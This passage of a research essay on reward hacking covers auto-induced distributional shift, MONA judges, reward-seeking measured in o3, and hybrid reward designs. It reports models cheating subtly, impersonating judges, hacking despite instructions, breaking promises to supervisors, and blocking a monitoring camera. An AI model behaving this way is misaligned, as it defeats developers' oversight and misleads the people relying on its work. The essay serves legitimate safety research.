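Even when the reward stops at the end of each task, an agent can learn to influence later ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For example, an algorithm that predicts clicks for a news service can become more accurate by getting better at predicting or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Training that ignores the effect on future readers normally keeps the algorithm from learning to drive readers away, and Krueger and colleagues tested whether it always does.

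In one of their tests, the agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is an investment, like the date repair. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should ignore the later gain and defect, and agents trained with REINFORCE almost always defected.

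Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth. Many agents now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each agent's own updates still took no account of future rewards, but selection between agents favored behavior that led to higher rewards later. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the cooperator is more likely to survive even if selection is based only on the latest round.

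Cooperation can also arise without selection. Krueger and colleagues trained single agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, again with a discount factor of 0. Three of the five agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher. This makes the agent overestimate how much cooperating earns in the current round. GRPO should avoid this problem within a group if all attempts start from the same saved state, because the choices made in those attempts can't have affected that state.

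Developers also select between agents. Suppose a company gives three versions of an agent to different customers for three months and keeps the version with the best results. That version may have done best by repairing the causes of faults or by discouraging customers with difficult requests. Either can happen even if training never passed reward from one task to another.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates the agents through copies of the environment so that each one inherits the results of another's actions. Context swapping brought cooperation close to its level without population-based training, although cooperation still reached up to 20% with ten agents and replacement after every round. The method didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests and the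 mix of readers faster.

Context swapping would also be a poor remedy for a developer who wants lasting improvements. It works by giving the benefit of an agent's investment to somebody else, so it would remove the incentive to repair the date fault as well as the incentive to drive customers away. In the prisoner's dilemma test, cooperation counts as failure only because the trainer wanted a short-sighted agent.

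### What a judge can miss

A judge can't reward an improvement whose value it doesn't recognise. Suppose the judge predicts that the date fault will recur in 10% of later tasks instead of 30%. It then forecasts that the repair will save 20 minutes over the next 20 tasks, less than the 30 extra minutes the repair takes, so training favours the patch. Real outcomes would reveal the mistake, but MONA doesn't use them in the reward.

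Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may reduce performance. They give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning such a move. It could still outperform its judge in other ways, since recognising a good plan is usually easier than inventing one or carrying it out.

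A judge's approval can be useful even when it is flawed. In the programming experiment, the judge ignored test coverage, yet the MONA agent wrote better code than the agent with ordinary training. But that judge only had to avoid encouraging a bad habit. To get an agent to spend 30 extra minutes on a repair, a judge has to estimate that the benefit justifies the time.

An agent can also persuade the judge that its work is better than it is, as the shopping assistants in the RLHS study did. Letting the agent explain its action may help the judge see a benefit it would have missed, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes hacking within a single step more likely. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites models that learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice, or to trick the judge by impersonating it.

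Farquhar and colleagues argue against using the RLHS remedy of simulated consequences for future systems with superhuman abilities. They think it will be safer to keep consequences out of the reward and use other methods against persuasion. Nobody has yet shown that those methods are reliable enough for a judge that has to estimate the value of months of later work.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected that developers could detect and fix most hacks before those hacks did serious harm, and advised improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

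Reward hacking has become a more pressing problem since then. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that it was increasingly evident in early and mid 2025. Telling a model not to hack did not reliably prevent it. In one set of tests, a model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. But evaluators could see these hacks, so the results don't show that monitoring has failed. The case for MONA would be much stronger if developers found hacks that had escaped their monitors for a long time.

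### Does training teach agents to seek reward?

An agent that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could cause problems with either kind of reward, by tailoring its work to the judge or to the tests that measure later success. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measured this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

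When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that follows the developer's intentions. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

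| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed style preferences more, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Little changed when the documents described two authorities and neither was a grader. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

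The versions of o3 came from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the released model. The effect may not occur in every model. In December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same method did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3, either before or after reinforcement learning.

One explanation is that training reinforces any trait that tends to accompany high scores. Suppose half of an agent's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 80% of the time compared with 70% for the rest. Training will make such reasoning more common even if the reasoning didn't cause the extra successes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simulations with GRPO, traits became more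 common if they accompanied high reward and less common if they accompanied low reward, but a trait that never appeared in any attempt couldn't spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) introduced a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, learning one project's conventions helps only with that project, while working out what the grader rewards can help on any project. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with a simple mathematical model.

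These studies give developers a reason to check for reward-seeking as training continues, but they don't show that longer horizons make it worse. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of training and did not compare rewards with different delays. Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, thinks long-horizon training may be the most critical source of misalignment, but this is a starting point for its research rather than a result.

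A longer horizon could increase or reduce reward-seeking. An agent with memory might use earlier tasks to learn what the grader rewards and exploit this in later ones. But if success depends on many different tests that the agent can't predict, guessing what the grader rewards may help less than doing good work. Using a judge doesn't avoid the problem, because the judge is also a grader. A useful experiment would be to train the same model on the same tasks with rewards that cover one, three or ten tasks, and then measure reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues did.

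### Designs in between

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The judge predicts whether the action would help the judge finish the job itself.
2. The judge predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast.
4. The judge finishes the job in a simulation or in the real environment, and the result becomes the approval.
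5. The agent finishes the job in a simulation, and the result becomes the approval.
6. The agent finishes the job in the real environment, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary training.

They expect predicting usefulness to often be the best choice, and they used it in their main experiments. Three compromises look most practical for rewarding lasting improvements.

**A short horizon followed by a forecast.** The trainer can count real rewards for the next M steps and use the judge's estimate for everything after that:

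E[rᴵᵢ + γrᴵᵢ₊₁ + … + γᴹrᴵᵢ₊ᴹ] + rᴬᵢ₊ᴹ₊₁

This makes the judge's errors less important. With no discounting, five later tasks recover an average of 15 of the 30 extra minutes that the date repair takes. The repair then comes out ahead if the judge expects the remaining 15 tasks to save more than 15 minutes, which it will if it puts the chance of recurrence above 10%. With no measured tasks, its estimate would have to be above 15%. The real rate is 30%, so the short horizon lets the judge underestimate it by more.

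The agent can still prepare a hack that increases its reward within those five tasks. Farquhar and colleagues also note that rewards beyond the window still affect training indirectly, because they shape the agent's behaviour in the window's later steps. In the grid world, longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

Rewarding the agent for the results of a frozen executor model, as SkillOS does, can reward a useful procedure that no judge would have recognised. It also stops the agent and the executor from adapting to each other during training. But the loan experiment showed that the agent can learn how a frozen model reacts and exploit it. Testing the agent's work with several executors, including some it never trained with, should make this harder. The later tests would still need protection, because a stored answer to one of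 them would help every executor.

A developer could train the judge on records of other agents' past repairs and how later tasks went, then freeze it before training the new agent. The judge could learn from these records which kinds of work last. The new agent's own later results would not affect its reward, so finding a new way to tamper with later tests would earn it nothing extra unless the judge already scored that kind of work highly.

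A judge like this can also learn to reward cheating. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, traders in a prediction market for the loan task might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, so the market's forecast would encourage the hack. A judge that learned from past agents' scores could similarly approve of work that had raised scores by cheating. The developer would need to check the past results carefully and remove or correct those that came from hacks.

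The judge would become less accurate as the agent found new ways of working, so the developer would want to update it. If the new data include the agent's own results, a hack that succeeds in one round can raise the judge's forecasts in the next, which brings back a slower version of the incentive that MONA removes. Developers could reduce this risk by using only independent agents' results or having people investigate surprising results before adding them. Either would slow learning from the unexpected improvements that are the main reason to use real outcomes.

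| Design | Advantage over an ordinary judge | How hacking can return |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, then a forecast | Makes errors in the forecast less important | Hacks that pay off before the cutoff |
| Frozen executor | Rewards benefits that nobody predicted | Work that exploits the executor or the later tests |
| Judge trained on other agents' results | Learns which kinds of work have lasted | Past hacks in the data, or updates based on the agent's own results |

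No published study seems to have compared these designs on the same agents and tasks. A fair comparison would give each design the same amount of computation. It would also include useful repairs that a judge is likely to undervalue, and hacks that raise the measured results. Researchers would have to be able to detect the hacks from information not used in the reward, so that they don't mistake high-scoring hacks for real improvements.
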